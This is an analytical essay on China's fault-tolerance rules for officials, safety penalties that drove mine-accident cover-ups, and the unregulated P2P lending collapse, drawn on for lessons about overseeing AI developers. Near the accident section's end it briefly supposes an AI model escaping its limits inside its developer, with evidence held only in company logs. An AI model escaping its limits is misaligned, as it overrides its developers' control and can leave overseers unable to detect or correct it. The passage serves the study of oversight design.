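Xie's case fits the motive test best, because the purpose was development and nobody found a bribe. The fit is still imperfect, because the test covers unintentional errors and Xie let the omissions through deliberately.

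The experience test counts against Xie. Nothing in Cang's account suggests that Xie misunderstood the rules. Xie designed the staged approval because the standard process had blocked the project. Xie's defenders could read the test as also protecting people who are the first to try something, but that reading would protect anyone who broke a rule in a new way.

The result of the prohibition test depends on whether the regulations banned staged approval or simply did not provide for it, and Cang does not say which. The commission found a violation, which suggests some kind of ban, but Cang mentions no superior who told Xie to stop.

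The staged approval is hard to call an experiment. Xie limited it to one phase and attached a condition, as a good trial would, but there is no sign that anyone planned to find out whether staged inspections were safe or to decide afterwards whether other projects should have them. Xie postponed part of a safety check, which may have been reasonable because the missing indicators concerned the second phase and the permit covered only the first. The delay would have been more dangerous if the builders had poured the first phase's foundations and then found that the second phase's requirements affected them.

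The good outcome is weak evidence that the decision was safe. Suppose one in 50 postponed checks would have found a serious defect. Then 49 out of 50 officials who postpone a check will have a record as clean as Xie's. If their superiors promote them all, their colleagues will conclude that the check doesn't matter much, and will keep believing it until a building turns out to have a serious defect.

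Yan Zhen, a lawyer in Nanjing, told Cang that tolerance does not cover violations of Party discipline or the law, or lawful actions that lead to serious safety incidents, severe pollution or major public incidents. Xie's approval broke regulations but still qualified for tolerance. Xie would have lost that protection for the same decision if it had contributed to a serious accident. Excluding serious accidents reassures the public, but officials then have the most to fear from disclosure when other cities most need the information.

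The commission may also have found it easy to be lenient because it was part of the Party organisation in a city that had made the park one of its key projects for 2023. A body with no stake in the park might have asked more about the shelters.

### Reporting a risk beforehand

Huai'an has also tried to get officials to report risks earlier. In 2024 it began issuing guidelines for reporting risks in critical areas of work, and in 2025 its Hongze district set out 17 risk-reporting scenarios to guide officials who try something new. Cang does not list the scenarios or mention any promise that reporting a risk will make it easier for officials to get tolerance later.

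Reporting a problem ought to help an official's case for forgiveness, because it is evidence of an honest motive and proper procedure, two of the six factors in the 2018 opinion. It also gives superiors a chance to correct the problem before it harms anyone.

But it can also hurt the official's case under the prohibition test. Suppose Xie had written to the city government about the missing indicators. If the city had told Xie to wait, going ahead would have been open defiance. If it had approved the plan, the city's leaders would have shared the blame for any accident. Their safest course would have been a vague reply or none. Silence might have helped Xie by showing that nobody had prohibited anything, but then the report would have protected Xie without making the building any safer.

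Officials who report too much may get into trouble too. In April 2026 a *People's Daily* commentary criticised grassroots officials who asked for instructions on trivial matters, and accused them of passing the buck and "lying flat", slang for doing the bare minimum (CNA's *People's Daily* (2026), from Taiwan's Central News Agency). The criticism was probably fair for some of them, but an official with a small doubt about a new system cannot know before reporting it whether superiors will consider it trivial.

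Huai'an could make reporting much more attractive to officials by promising that a timely report will count in their favour and by requiring superiors to give a clear answer within a week or two.

### How often officials receive forgiveness

Between January and October 2024, authorities in Hangzhou, a city of more than 12 million people, handled 43 fault-tolerance and correction cases and granted tolerance or reduced penalties for 89 people. Over the same period, Wuhan's Jiang'an district did so for five officials. Other cities were still working out their procedures. Guangzhou's discipline commission issued guidance on handling these cases in September 2024, and Tianjin's commission studied how to apply tolerance to state-owned enterprises that December.

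The Hangzhou figures show that the rules are in use. They don't show how many officials hoped for forgiveness but didn't get it, so nobody can calculate the odds of being forgiven. They also count full forgiveness and reduced penalties together, and don't show whether the 89 people had tried something useful or whether any had come forward voluntarily.

### Evidence from state-owned enterprises

The best evidence that fault tolerance changes behaviour comes from company finance. *The fault-tolerant and error-correction mechanism* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2023) studied whether the rules helped state firms put their capital to better use. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. In an invented example, if a score for investment efficiency rose from 50 to 58 in firms covered by the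 rules and from 50 to 53 in other firms, the estimated effect of the rules would be 5 points. The method relies on the assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which could be wrong if, for example, the places that adopted fault tolerance first were also reforming their state firms in other ways.

Li and colleagues found that the rules significantly improved capital allocation, and that the result held up in further tests. Firms also performed better. The researchers attributed the improvement to executives becoming more willing to take risks and to better internal governance. The benefits were larger in firms whose executives had been more cautious.

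This counts in favour of the policy. Executives of state firms have much the same reasons for caution as officials. Some had probably been turning down good investments, and the rules seem to have helped. Executives at a private AI developer, who may own a share of the company, usually need less encouragement to take risks.

The study does not measure safety or candour. A firm can invest more profitably while having more accidents, and executives can take more risks without becoming more willing to admit that one went wrong. The effects were also stronger in firms with weaker internal governance and less outside supervision. These firms may have had the most room for improvement, but if the same pattern held for physical dangers, the rules would increase risk-taking most in the firms with the least oversight.

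### What officials told Banyuetan

In June 2026 Banyuetan published a much gloomier account of local government. Officials it interviewed felt busier than ever but achieved less, according to The Star's *More red tape, less progress*. Some said fear of complaints and of being held accountable still discouraged initiative, despite the fault-tolerance rules. One township official said the first thought about any task was whether it "could cause trouble".

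The officials protected themselves with paperwork, and some compiled records after the event for inspectors to find. A village official complained that settling a dispute between neighbours, which had once taken a conversation, now often required forms, digital uploads and a full audio and video record. Superiors also demanded statistics on very tight deadlines, and some officials admitted to responding with outdated or fabricated data.

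The fabrication is the most worrying part for anyone who wants to learn from trials, because a government that receives invented figures about routine matters has little reason to trust figures about its experiments. But it is not direct evidence that the fault-tolerance rules have failed, since officials blamed it on impossible deadlines rather than on fear of admitting a failed reform.

Banyuetan's interviews cannot show how common any of this is, but they agree with *Bureaucratic Avoidance in China's Local Governments* (2026). That study, based on academic fieldwork in six provinces, found that the central government's efforts to strengthen accountability and reduce "formalism" (putting form and process ahead of results) were making formalism worse. The government's efforts to reduce formalism include a 21-article regulation, published in August 2025, to cut the burden of meetings and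 reports on local officials (Cao, 2025, *Measures aim to curb formalism at grassroots*).

Officials' caution has also lasted for years. In November 2018 Xi defended leniency by observing that people who wash more dishes are likely to break more. In January 2020 he complained about officials who worried about this and would rather do nothing than risk an incident. Shen Guohua was still arguing against the same attitude in September 2025. Officials might have been even more timid without the 2018 opinion, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

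Li and colleagues could still be right about state firms. A bad investment has a measurable cost, and an executive can point to others that did well. A township official has more ways to get into trouble, including one-vote vetoes, and less to gain from taking risks.

### Forgiveness that comes too late

Officials have to decide whether to start a trial long before anyone decides whether to forgive its failure. For example, an official might have an idea for a trial with a 70% chance of success. Success would improve the official's career prospects by 2 points, and failure would reduce them by 10 unless superiors forgave it. Without forgiveness, the expected gain is 1.4 points and the expected loss is 3, so the official would not start the trial. It becomes attractive only if the official thinks forgiveness is more than 53% likely. If even a forgiven failure reduces the official's prospects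 by 2 points, because the investigation delays a promotion or starts rumours, that threshold rises to 67%.

Hardly any official could tell whether the real chance was above or below that, because the six factors have no weights and the list of forgiven cases includes no refusals for comparison. The superior who encouraged a trial may have moved to another city by the time it fails, and the new superior may prefer to blame a predecessor's project rather than share responsibility for it.

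In a December 2024 speech, Xi replied that discipline gives officials freedom because it marks the boundaries within which they can act boldly. This argument is reasonable and close to the one Fan Zijun made for Wuhan's clause in 2010. But it works only if officials know beforehand where the boundaries are, and Xie's case makes them less clear. An official reading about it would learn that breaking an approval rule for a key project could lead to promotion, but not which rules or projects this applied to.

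The Diplomat's *When Mistakes Need a Manual* (2025) argued that no set of rules could solve the problem. It said the anti-corruption campaign had paralysed the whole bureaucracy, and that officials could not be creative while worrying about their careers. That is too sweeping, since Heffer and Schubert found city governments authorising more trials over the 2010s. But officials have no reason to expect discipline to ease soon. The *Resolution of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (October 2026) committed the Party to continuing strict self-governance, and credited years of stringent measures with curbing its worst problems.

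Experts quoted in the Banyuetan story wanted clearer criteria for tolerance and more use of precedents. Both would help officials judge their chances of being forgiven, especially if the precedents included cases where tolerance was refused. The experts also wanted the government to assess officials more by outcomes and less by process. That would reduce paperwork, but it would disadvantage an official whose carefully designed trial happened to fail.

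Shenzhen has made a firmer promise to researchers. Under a document reported by the South China Morning Post, they should not face punishment or worse appraisals if their state-funded projects fail for reasons such as market changes, or remain incomplete because they had to explore new methods. They should also still be allowed to apply for government funding. Researchers can therefore know, before starting a project, roughly what will happen if it fails.

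The city can be this generous because a failed research project mostly wastes the city's own money. It could not safely make the same promise to an official who skips safety checks, since other people would bear the consequences. It could make a narrower promise, such as not penalizing officials who report a fault within a day during a city-approved trial, provided they did not hide it or cause it deliberately. Officials could rely on that promise without guessing how a committee would later judge their motives.

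## Chinese workplace accidents: what severe penalties did to safety and reporting

China's fault tolerance does not extend to serious accidents, for which the government penalizes officials. Since 2004 it has set limits on how many people may die in accidents each year, and since 2018 a single serious accident has been enough to rule out a local leader's promotion. Recorded accidents have fallen a great deal, but the officials who face these penalties also help produce the records.

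China officially recorded more than 19,800 workplace accidents and over 18,000 deaths in 2025, down 8.7% and 7% from the year before, according to *Workplace accidents and deaths decline in 2025* (Jiang, 2026). Nine "major" accidents, normally defined in Chinese statistics as those with at least ten deaths, killed 129 people, less than 1% of all deaths. Most victims died in smaller accidents, which attract less attention and are easier to hide.

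### Death ceilings

In 2004 China's central government began setting each province a limit on accidental deaths for each category of accident. Officials were less likely to be promoted if deaths in their province exceeded a limit. Fisman and Wang (2017) call these limits "death ceilings" in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*.

Cities used similar targets. In its work-safety plan for 2018, Chongqing's municipal government (2017) aimed to cut deaths by 5% and have no more than 20 "larger" accidents, the grade just below "major".

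Fisman and Wang compared the number of deaths each province reported with its ceiling. If everyone reports honestly, then among provinces with a ceiling of 200 deaths, for example, about as many should report 198 as 202. Instead, they found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category, with reports bunched just below it and few just above.

A sharp break at the limit suggests that officials manipulated the figures. They may also have worked harder on safety as they approached the limit, which could explain some of the pattern, since a province can close its coal mines in December. But accidents are partly a matter of luck, so improving safety is a much less reliable way to finish just under a limit than altering the figures. Suppose a province's safety measures hold the expected number of deaths at 195. Even if deaths occur one at a time and independently, the province will still exceed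 200 in about one year in three. To be 95% sure of staying within a limit of 200, it would have to bring the expected number down to about 178, and its reports would then mostly fall well below 200.

The ceilings probably saved some lives too. Deaths fell further in provinces that also gave municipal officials safety incentives. These officials had more direct influence over local workplaces than a provincial governor did, but they also had easier access to the records. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised people who design such incentives to imagine themselves as a safety inspector, who can respond by making work safer or by manipulating the measure.

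Fisman and Wang's earlier paper, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), gives another reason to think that some of the improvement was real. They found that the worker death rate at politically connected companies was two to three times that at other companies, but that the gap was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotion depended on meeting safety targets. The most likely reason is that regulators became less willing to overlook violations at connected companies. But connected companies may also find it easier to keep deaths out of the statistics, and regulators with targets to meet have more reason to help them.

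### The one-vote veto of 2018

National rules on local leaders' responsibility for work safety make the heads of the local Party committee and government the "first" people responsible for it. In 2018 most provinces issued regulations that applied the one-vote veto to workplace safety, so that one serious accident disqualified an official from promotion. (Fujian's rules of that year promised fault tolerance in the same article as tighter constraints.)

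In *Remedy or Retreat?* (2025), the economists Yi Chen, Qiang He, Jiaqi Liu and Li-An Zhou examined how officials reacted. SCCEI, a Stanford University research centre, summarised the paper in *How Zero-Tolerance Accountability Rules Can Produce “Lying Flat” Officials*. The economists compiled daily records for 276 cities from 2015 to 2022, covering workplace accidents with three or more deaths (which they call major accidents), new company registrations, and penalties for environmental and safety violations. They compared each city government's actions in the 28 days before an accident with those in the 28 days after.

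The method relies on accidents happening at unplanned times. A city's economy, mayor and budget are usually much the same a week after an explosion as a week before, so if company registrations suddenly rise after the explosion, the accident is a plausible cause.

Before the veto, company registrations rose by about 9.7% after an accident and environmental penalties by about 2.8%. Local governments can process registration applications faster, and the number of new companies counts in officials' appraisals. Chen and colleagues concluded that officials were trying to make up for the accident by doing better elsewhere. The response was strongest among younger mayors and others with good prospects of promotion, who had the most to lose.

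Under the veto, neither registrations nor penalties changed significantly after an accident. Chen and colleagues argue that officials stopped trying because nothing they did could save their promotion. This explanation fits the details well, especially the sharp drop in the response among ambitious officials. A 2019 central government document also acknowledged that overuse of vetoes had led officials to "lie flat".

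The evidence for "lying flat" is narrower than the phrase suggests. It shows that officials stopped making an extra effort after an accident, but not that they did less than before, because registrations and penalties stayed about the same. Some of the extra effort had been of little use. The new companies had less registered capital on average, probably because officials were approving marginal applications to improve the numbers. Losing the extra environmental work was more serious, since sulphur dioxide emissions from monitored companies had fallen in the weeks after an accident.

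The later result is also harder to measure. By 2022 there were only about a sixth as many accidents to study as in 2017, so a response of the old size would be harder to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. The pandemic disrupted company registrations for much of the period as well. If officials had become better at hiding accidents, the data would contain only those too conspicuous to hide, which may call for a different response.

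### How much of the fall was real

Recorded accidents with three or more deaths fell 83%, from 223 in 2017 to 39 in 2022. SCCEI's summary attributes this drop to the veto. But the comparison of 28-day periods cannot show that, because it measures what officials did after an accident, not how many accidents the veto prevented. To estimate the number prevented, researchers would need data from similar cities without a veto, or at least from provinces that adopted it at different times.

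Deaths were already falling before 2018. Coal mine accidents killed an average of 7,619 people a year from 1996 to 2000 and 931 in 2014, according to official figures in Radio Free Asia's *China Cites Rise in Coal Deaths Despite Drive to Cut Output*. Deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from 6.1 in 1990 to 0.24 in 2014, partly because the government closed many of the most dangerous small mines. A closed mine has no accidents to report or hide, so this part of the improvement is unlikely to reflect underreporting. The death ceilings were in force for part of the period and may have helped, but the one-vote veto of 2018 came too late to affect these figures.

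Stopping at 2022 also makes the safety record look better. According to an official explanation of China's 2024 mine-safety measures, demand for coal surged after pandemic controls ended, prices rose, and mines produced more than they safely could. In February 2023 the collapse of an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia killed 53 people. Major mine accidents that year ended a decline that had lasted since 2008. The veto was in force throughout, so some of the earlier decline may have come from weaker demand for coal.

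Officials may also have hidden some of these accidents. If they recorded all of them in 2017 but hid half in 2022, the true number in 2022 would have been 78 instead of 39, and accidents would still have fallen by 65%. Concealment could explain the whole drop only if officials hid 184 accidents in 2022 that killed at least 552 people. That is hard to believe, even where local officials and companies cooperate closely. Much of the fall was therefore probably real, although it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of it the veto caused.

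Officials can escape the veto by recording two deaths in an accident that killed three, without hiding the whole accident. Researchers could look for this the way Fisman and Wang looked for manipulation at the death ceilings. If accidents with exactly two recorded deaths became unusually common after 2018, some of them probably killed more than two people.

### Who hides accidents

Chinese investigators have documented many cover-ups, some involving the people whose careers the veto threatens. In April 2023, authorities in Hebei province said they were investigating a county's mayor and Party secretary for hiding the death toll of a mine accident the previous September, according to South China Morning Post's *China pledges ‘crackdown on cover-ups’ after recent deadly mining disaster*. That accident happened in 2022, the year with only 39 recorded accidents. Another accident, at a coal mine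 in Fuxin, Liaoning province, became public only days later, and investigators suspected one of Fuxin's deputy mayors of taking part in the cover-up.

The Fuxin case also shows how many people a cover-up can involve. China Daily reported that authorities held 84 people accountable and found that the company had hidden three other accidents at the same mine. After a blast at the Jikun coal mine, the head of a mortuary issued fake death certificates. Authorities also handed over a hospital's director of outpatient services for prosecution (China Daily's *Company executives held accountable for covering up deadly mine blast*).

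In a case from May 2026, officials falsified only the time of an accident. Five people had died when a hillside collapsed during illegal phosphate mining in Huize county, Yunnan. The heads of the county's emergency management and natural resources departments agreed to change the time from 2:30 am to 4:30 am, which would have made a slow official response look faster. The county government passed the false time to its superiors, but the police had already logged an emergency call at 2:58 am, according to China Daily's *Two officials falsified time of Huize mine accident* (2026). A deputy township head had led 18 inspections that year before the accident, and none had found illegal mining.

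The longest-running case involves a group of iron mines in Daixian county, Shanxi. In October 2026 a court sentenced 41 people over accidents there, including seven for failing to report them. The court counted 48 accidents and 54 deaths between 2006 and 2022 (China Daily's *Shanxi court sentences 41 people over fatal mine accidents* (2026)). An earlier government investigation had found that the mining company hid 43 deaths in 40 accidents, according to Sixth Tone's *Mining Company in Shanxi Concealed 43 Deaths, Says Probe Report*. The media exposé that prompted the investigation had found only 17 deaths. If the court and the investigation counted the same accidents, the company hid about four in every five deaths.

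Daixian is strong evidence that companies can hide deaths for many years, but poor evidence that the veto makes them do so. Most of the period was before 2018, and nearly all the hidden accidents killed one person each, too few to trigger the veto. The company also had its own reasons to stay silent, since it lacked the proper safety permits and one of the mines' founders, Pan Dangren, had bribed officials with more than 8.62 million yuan ($1.29 million). Pan received seven years in prison for the accidents and eleven for the bribery, which the court combined into a 16-year sentence.

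The official explanation of the 2024 measures makes a similar distinction between companies and officials. It says concealment is widespread in some areas. According to the explanation, some mining companies spend heavily to hide accidents because they fear shutdowns and punishment, and some local regulators have financial ties to the mines and are unwilling or afraid to investigate. A few local governments have organised or joined cover-ups, which it attributes to their pursuit of economic growth. It does not mention the veto, but a government department has an obvious reason not to blame its own policy.

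These cases can't show how common concealment is, because investigators know only about the cover-ups that failed. A campaign against concealment will also uncover more cases even if officials and companies are hiding fewer accidents. The cases do show that people at every level from the mine to the county leadership hid accidents, and that concealment continued after the penalties became harsher.

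### Hiding the danger as well as the deaths

Companies that expect punishment for unsafe conditions also have a reason to hide those conditions before anyone dies. Hiding unsafe conditions may do more damage than hiding deaths, because it removes warnings that could have prevented deaths. In December 2026, Chinese state television reported that coal mines in Liupanshui, in Guizhou province, had covered their gas sensors and fabricated reports. A coal mine in Shaanxi where a major gas explosion occurred in 2023 had concealed 11 working areas from inspectors.

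False records can also hamper a rescue. On 22 May 2026, a gas explosion at the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi killed 82 people, left two missing and injured 128 (Global Times, *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation*, 2026). It was China's deadliest mine accident in more than a decade. Fortune (2026) reported that the blueprints the mine gave rescuers did not match its real layout, which slowed the search.

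The authorities already knew the mine was dangerous. The national mine safety regulator had put it on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024 because of its high gas content. Zhang (2026) reports in *In China's coal country, party chief called to account after fatal safety failures* that Zhao Yongjin, the county's Party secretary, had inspected the mine only a few months before the explosion. Zhao is now under investigation, as are three officials from the county's emergency management system. One disaster does not prove that the veto failed, since there might have been more without it. But although Zhao had strong career reasons to want a safe mine, such reasons don't help much when inspectors see only what the mine's operators choose to show them.

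### Records that the punished do not control

China's recent reforms are meant to make accidents harder to hide. Under the 2024 measures, mines should identify each person who goes underground and track their movements. Inspectors should compare a mine's reported output with its use of electricity and explosives, because a mine with secret working areas will use more of both than its reported output requires. The city of Huainan has told its police, health, social security and civil affairs departments to share information that might reveal hidden coal mine accidents. A company that can bribe a safety inspector will find it harder to keep a death out of all four departments' records.

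Shanxi's reward rules of June 2026 offer informants 30,000 to 60,000 yuan (roughly $4,500 to $9,000) for each hidden death they expose, up to 500,000 yuan in total. The reward doubles for employees and bereaved relatives who come forward within seven days. They are the people most likely to know about a death and the people a company is most likely to pay to stay silent, so the reward has to compete with the company's offer.

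County governments verify claims about hidden accidents of the lowest grade, city governments those of the next grade, and provincial governments the most serious ones. A higher government can take over a case but does not have to. This is a weakness in the rules, because a complaint from an informant who suspects county leaders of a cover-up may go back to the county. Local governments also control what the public learns after an investigation. In February 2026 the Ministry of Emergency Management promised closer oversight of local governments that conceal investigation reports or delay their release (Caixin's *China Pushes Local Officials to Stop Hiding Accident Reports* (2026)).

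The 2024 measures also give mines more reason to hide accidents. A mine must stop production after any fatal accident, and after one of the "larger" grade or above it must install automated systems before it can reopen. Both requirements make sense for safety. But the government itself says companies hide accidents because they fear shutdowns, and the measures make shutdowns more certain for companies that report. They will reduce concealment only if the new checks raise the chance of getting caught enough to outweigh this incentive.

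Officials respond to the measures that decide their careers. Wu, Feng and Ma, in *The Role of Career Incentives in Environmental Regulation*, studied a one-vote veto for pollution in 286 Chinese cities and found that it significantly reduced industrial sulphur dioxide emissions, but brought improvement only in the pollutants that counted in appraisals. For workplace accidents, officials are appraised on the recorded number of deaths. An official can lower that number by making mines safer or by falsifying the record, and under the veto both help the official's career equally unless the falsification is discovered. Harsher penalties therefore improve safety most where someone other than the official records the deaths.

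A mine owner does not fully control the evidence of an accident, because a death leaves a body and a family, and often a hospital file or an emergency call. If an AI model escapes its limits inside the company that built it and harms nobody outside, the only evidence may be in logs that the company owns. If a regulator without access to those logs punished such failures as severely as China punishes mine accidents, the company would have a stronger reason to hide them than Daixian's mine owners had, and a better chance of succeeding.

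## Online peer-to-peer lending in China: an experiment without limits

China treated its online lenders very differently from its mine owners. From 2007 to 2015 the government imposed almost no rules on peer-to-peer (P2P) lending platforms, websites that matched savers with borrowers. By late 2020 it had closed them all. In August 2020 the chairman of the banking regulator said that failed platforms still owed investors more than 800 billion yuan ($115 billion), according to BloombergQuint's *China’s Peer-to-Peer Lending Purge Leaves $115 Billion in Losses*.

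### How platforms turned into banks

In its original form, a P2P platform connects borrowers with lenders. For example, a shopkeeper asks to borrow 10,000 yuan, the platform checks the shopkeeper's credit, and 20 savers lend 500 yuan each. The platform takes a fee. If the shopkeeper defaults, the savers bear the loss.

In 2006 Tang Ning founded CreditEase, one of the first Chinese firms in the business, and the online platform Paipaidai followed in 2007. CreditEase never fully fitted the notice-board model. Tang and other executives lent to borrowers themselves, then split up the loans and sold them to savers as investments, according to *回看宜信20年，如何从P2P探索者，走向立案侦查、资不抵债* (An, 2026), a history of the company. By 2011 Tang personally had at least 2 billion yuan out on loan.

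Platforms promised savers returns of 10% or more when a one-year bank deposit paid 1.75%, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s P2P ‘financial refugees’ face never ending wait*. As more platforms opened, they competed by promising to repay savers even if borrowers defaulted. *Why did the Peer-to-peer Lending Market Fail in China* (Huang, 2022) explains that these guarantees had turned almost all platforms into unlicensed banks by 2016. Platforms pooled savers' money in reserve funds to cover defaults, but a few defaults could empty a fund, and savers who feared this would rush to withdraw.

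*Too Much Technology and Too Little Regulation* (Chen, Deakin and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with executives, lawyers and officials in five Chinese cities in 2017 and 2018. One executive described a well-known platform that had more than 10,000 employees promoting it in the street. The platform charged borrowers 30% a year, paid savers 10%, and used the difference to cover its risks.

### From Ezubao to the last platform

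The warning signs were public by mid-2015. Beijing Review (2015) reported that another 419 platforms had run into difficulty since January, 7.5 times as many as in the same period of 2014. That July, ten central government bodies issued a guideline on internet finance. They included measures against risk but also told supervisors to simplify their procedures and fully support the industry, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *China issues comprehensive regulations on internet finance*.

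The platform Ezubao opened in July 2014, promised returns of 9% to 14.6%, and collapsed in December 2015. Police arrested 21 people on suspicion of cheating about 900,000 investors out of 50 billion yuan (Fortune (2016)). The chairman admitted at trial that Ezubao had invented projects to raise money. Ezubao raised over 74.5 billion yuan in total, according to *金融央地关系视角下的 P2P 网络借贷监管* (Guo (2016)), a study of how central and local governments shared the supervision of P2P lending. The difference is probably money that Ezubao paid back to earlier investors to keep the scheme going.

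In August 2016 the banking regulator and three other central bodies issued interim rules that barred platforms from taking deposits or guaranteeing repayment. An individual could borrow at most 200,000 yuan from one platform and 1 million yuan from all platforms combined, and companies could borrow five times as much. But the rules did not limit a platform's total lending or require a minimum level of capital.

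Outstanding loans kept growing, from 816 billion yuan at the end of 2016 (TechNode's *From the archives the P2P lending fiasco that made regulators fear Ant* (2020)) to a peak of 1.3 trillion yuan in late 2017 (Caixin's *Is China’s once booming P2P sector facing a dead end* (2019)). Between June and August 2018, 243 platforms failed, and savers protested in the streets. In November 2019 the government told the remaining platforms to become small-loan companies or close within two years. By mid-November 2020 none were left, according to Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020).

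Savers have recovered little. By February 2021 police had seized assets worth just over 80 billion yuan, about a tenth of the debt (Caixin's *Chinese Police Snatch Back 80 Billion Yuan From Disgraced P2P Platforms* (2021)).

### Why this was not a pilot

These years had little in common with China's national policy pilots, which ministries first tried at selected sites, even though people sometimes call the period an experiment. Any P2P platform could take money from savers anywhere in the country, and nobody set a date for deciding whether the industry should continue.

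In the early years, platforms also had no duty to register with a financial regulator or report their losses. An official in Wenzhou told Chen and colleagues that as late as 2015 the banking regulator knew little about what platforms were doing. The number of platforms is uncertain. The regulator reported more than 3,600 in November 2015 and about 5,000 at the peak, perhaps because the two figures cover different things.

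The 2016 rules also divided responsibility among several authorities. Under these rules, the banking regulator wrote the policy, provincial governments supervised the platforms, the industry ministry handled telecommunications, the police handled crime and internet security, and the internet regulator handled online information (China Banking Regulatory Commission's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Business Activities of Peer-to-peer Lending Information* (2016)).

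The government therefore tolerated the platforms without getting any information in return. A platform that admitted its borrowers were defaulting had no protection, and the admission could have started a run on its funds. Even an honest owner had good reason to keep quiet and hope that next month's savers would cover the shortfall.

### Local gains and distant losses

A platform brought its home city jobs and tax revenue, but most of the people it could hurt lived elsewhere. Guo gives the example of Niwodai, a Shanghai platform that had only 34.5% of its lenders and 4.9% of its borrowers in the city. If Niwodai had collapsed, governments elsewhere would have had to deal with about two-thirds of the angry lenders.

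Local governments mostly encouraged the industry. Fifteen provincial governments mentioned internet finance in their annual work reports for 2015, and 13 of them promised to promote it. Shaanxi announced a fund for rent subsidies and rewards in December 2015, the month Ezubao collapsed. Others became more cautious, and Beijing and Shanghai stopped registering new internet finance companies.

Guo warned in August 2016 that provinces should not delegate supervision to lower levels of government, because the smaller the area a government covers, the more of the victims will live outside it. Local finance bureaus handed the work to their districts anyway, and some districts had no staff for it, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Asian Legal Business in 2019. By then platforms had to submit accounts every month, but a former regulator said there was no time to analyse them.

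Shanghai's finance bureau had between 16 and 39 people at the end of 2016. The city had 454 platforms that April, so each official would have had to watch at least 11. In Hebei province, the platform operator Fincera said officials had failed to respond to 200 of its reports and requests.

Closer supervision seems to have helped. *Monitoring Fintech Firms*, a study of platform collapses, found that a platform 10% farther by road from the local regulator's office was 10.2% more likely to collapse. Part of this difference may be because dishonest owners chose distant premises, but the study used shocks outside the platforms' control to test for cause and effect.

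Officials who tolerated the growth had little reason to expect personal consequences soon. In June 2026 the authorities placed Chen Yujian, a vice mayor of Shanghai, under investigation after years of controversy over Chen's time in Songjiang, a district where a large platform had collapsed (Caixin's *P2P Meltdown*). The investigation may be unrelated to the platform, but if the two are connected, it came years too late to make anyone more careful.

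### Why a healthy platform proved little

Platforms often covered defaults themselves, even when they had no legal duty to, so savers saw no losses until the money ran out. Before then, a saver who received every payment on time might reasonably have concluded that the platform was sound.

Borrowers could also make bad loans look good by borrowing from one platform to repay another. Suppose someone borrows 10,000 yuan from platform A, then 12,000 from platform B to repay A with interest, then 14,400 from platform C to repay B. Platforms A and B both record a perfect repayment, although the borrower has repaid nothing from their own income. If C and its competitors stop lending, the next such borrower at A will default. Chen and colleagues heard that borrowers did repay old loans this way, and that a record of late payment didn't stop them from getting new ones.

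Fast growth hid losses in a simpler way, because new loans had not yet had time to go bad. The table combines Huang's figures for yearly P2P lending in China with an assumption that 10% of the money lent goes bad a year later. Real default rates varied, but a fixed rate isolates the effect of growth.

| Year | New lending ($ billion) | Last year's loans going bad ($ billion) | Bad loans as a share of new lending |
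|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 23.8 | 0.6 | 2.3% |
| 2015 | 97.6 | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 2016 | 201.3 | 9.8 | 4.8% |
| 2017 | 327.8 | 20.1 | 6.1% |
| 2018 | 207.6 | 32.8 | 15.8% |

The loans in this example default at the same rate every year. In 2015 a platform could easily have covered its losses with new savers' money, and its accounts would have looked fine. Once lending shrank in 2018, the defaults would have consumed almost a sixth of the money coming in.

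The platforms also depended on each other. Of the 100 largest, 78 used credit guarantee companies, many of which shut down after defaults, and chains of guarantees spread the damage. Fear also spread among savers. Li reports in *Essays on the Economics of Peer to Peer Lending* that after Ezubao collapsed, other platforms faced a higher risk of default and had to pay lenders more.

Even a few quiet months were little evidence that the platforms were safe. He and Li (2020), in *The failure of Chinese peer-to-peer lending platforms*, found that the owners of failing platforms were much less likely to run off with savers' money just before major political events. The owners may have expected the police to be more alert then, so a lull could mean that failures were still to come.

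### The case for leaving the platforms alone

Forbearance did have benefits. State-owned banks preferred to lend to state companies and other large firms, and a World Bank survey of 2,700 Chinese firms found that only 6% used bank finance for working capital. P2P interest rates were around 10% in 2015, about half the usual rate for informal private loans. In a survey of Paipaidai's members, nearly 60% had never borrowed before. If the government had banned the platforms in 2007, it would have prevented the frauds but also denied credit to many people who used it well.

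Most of the failures were not proven frauds. Of 6,292 recorded collapses, Huang attributes 19% to owners who absconded and 6% to fraud investigations. Most of the rest closed for reasons such as a cash shortage or the owner's decision to stop, though some of those owners may have been hiding wrongdoing.

The argument that nobody knew the right rules is only partly convincing. The platforms' risk to the whole financial system was hard to judge, and in 2017 the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors such risks, still saw both good and bad effects. But a Caixin editorial argued that people knew well between 2012 and 2015 that many platforms were illegally taking deposits and committing fraud. The government needed to enforce its existing laws against those offences.

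### Limits that would have cost little

A regulator that doesn't know which business models are dangerous can still limit how much anyone can lose. If China had limited each saver to 10,000 yuan on any one platform, Ezubao's 900,000 investors could have lost at most 9 billion yuan instead of 50 billion. Regulators drafted a similar limit in 2019, but they set it at 200,000 yuan, far above the average Ezubao loss of about 55,000.

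A fraudster would ignore such a limit unless someone else held the money. Small banks used to hold platforms' funds for 100,000 to 200,000 yuan a year, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the savings on a platform with 100 million yuan. Having a bank hold the funds would have made it harder for owners to run off with them, but not to invent borrowers. China did not require platforms to use such accounts until April 2016. Under Shenzhen's later registration rules, only big banks qualified, and they charged about ten times as much.

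The regulator could also have required each platform to report how many loans from each month had gone bad. That would have exposed the problem in the table, because new loans would no longer have masked defaults on older ones. The regulator could then have let platforms grow only after enough of their earlier loans had come due. Good platforms would have grown more slowly and some borrowers would have waited longer for credit, but these drawbacks are modest.

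A high capital requirement would have done more harm, because it would have kept out small newcomers. Huang still favours some barrier to entry, since platforms with fewer rivals have less need to offer reckless guarantees.

Britain brought its platforms under its main financial conduct regulator in April 2014, and they lent about $2 billion that year. China's platforms lent $201 billion in the year it issued its interim rules. Britain also had fewer platforms and more professional investors, so timing alone doesn't explain why its industry did better. But because the industry was still small, the British regulator could have closed a bad platform without putting much of the country's savings at risk.

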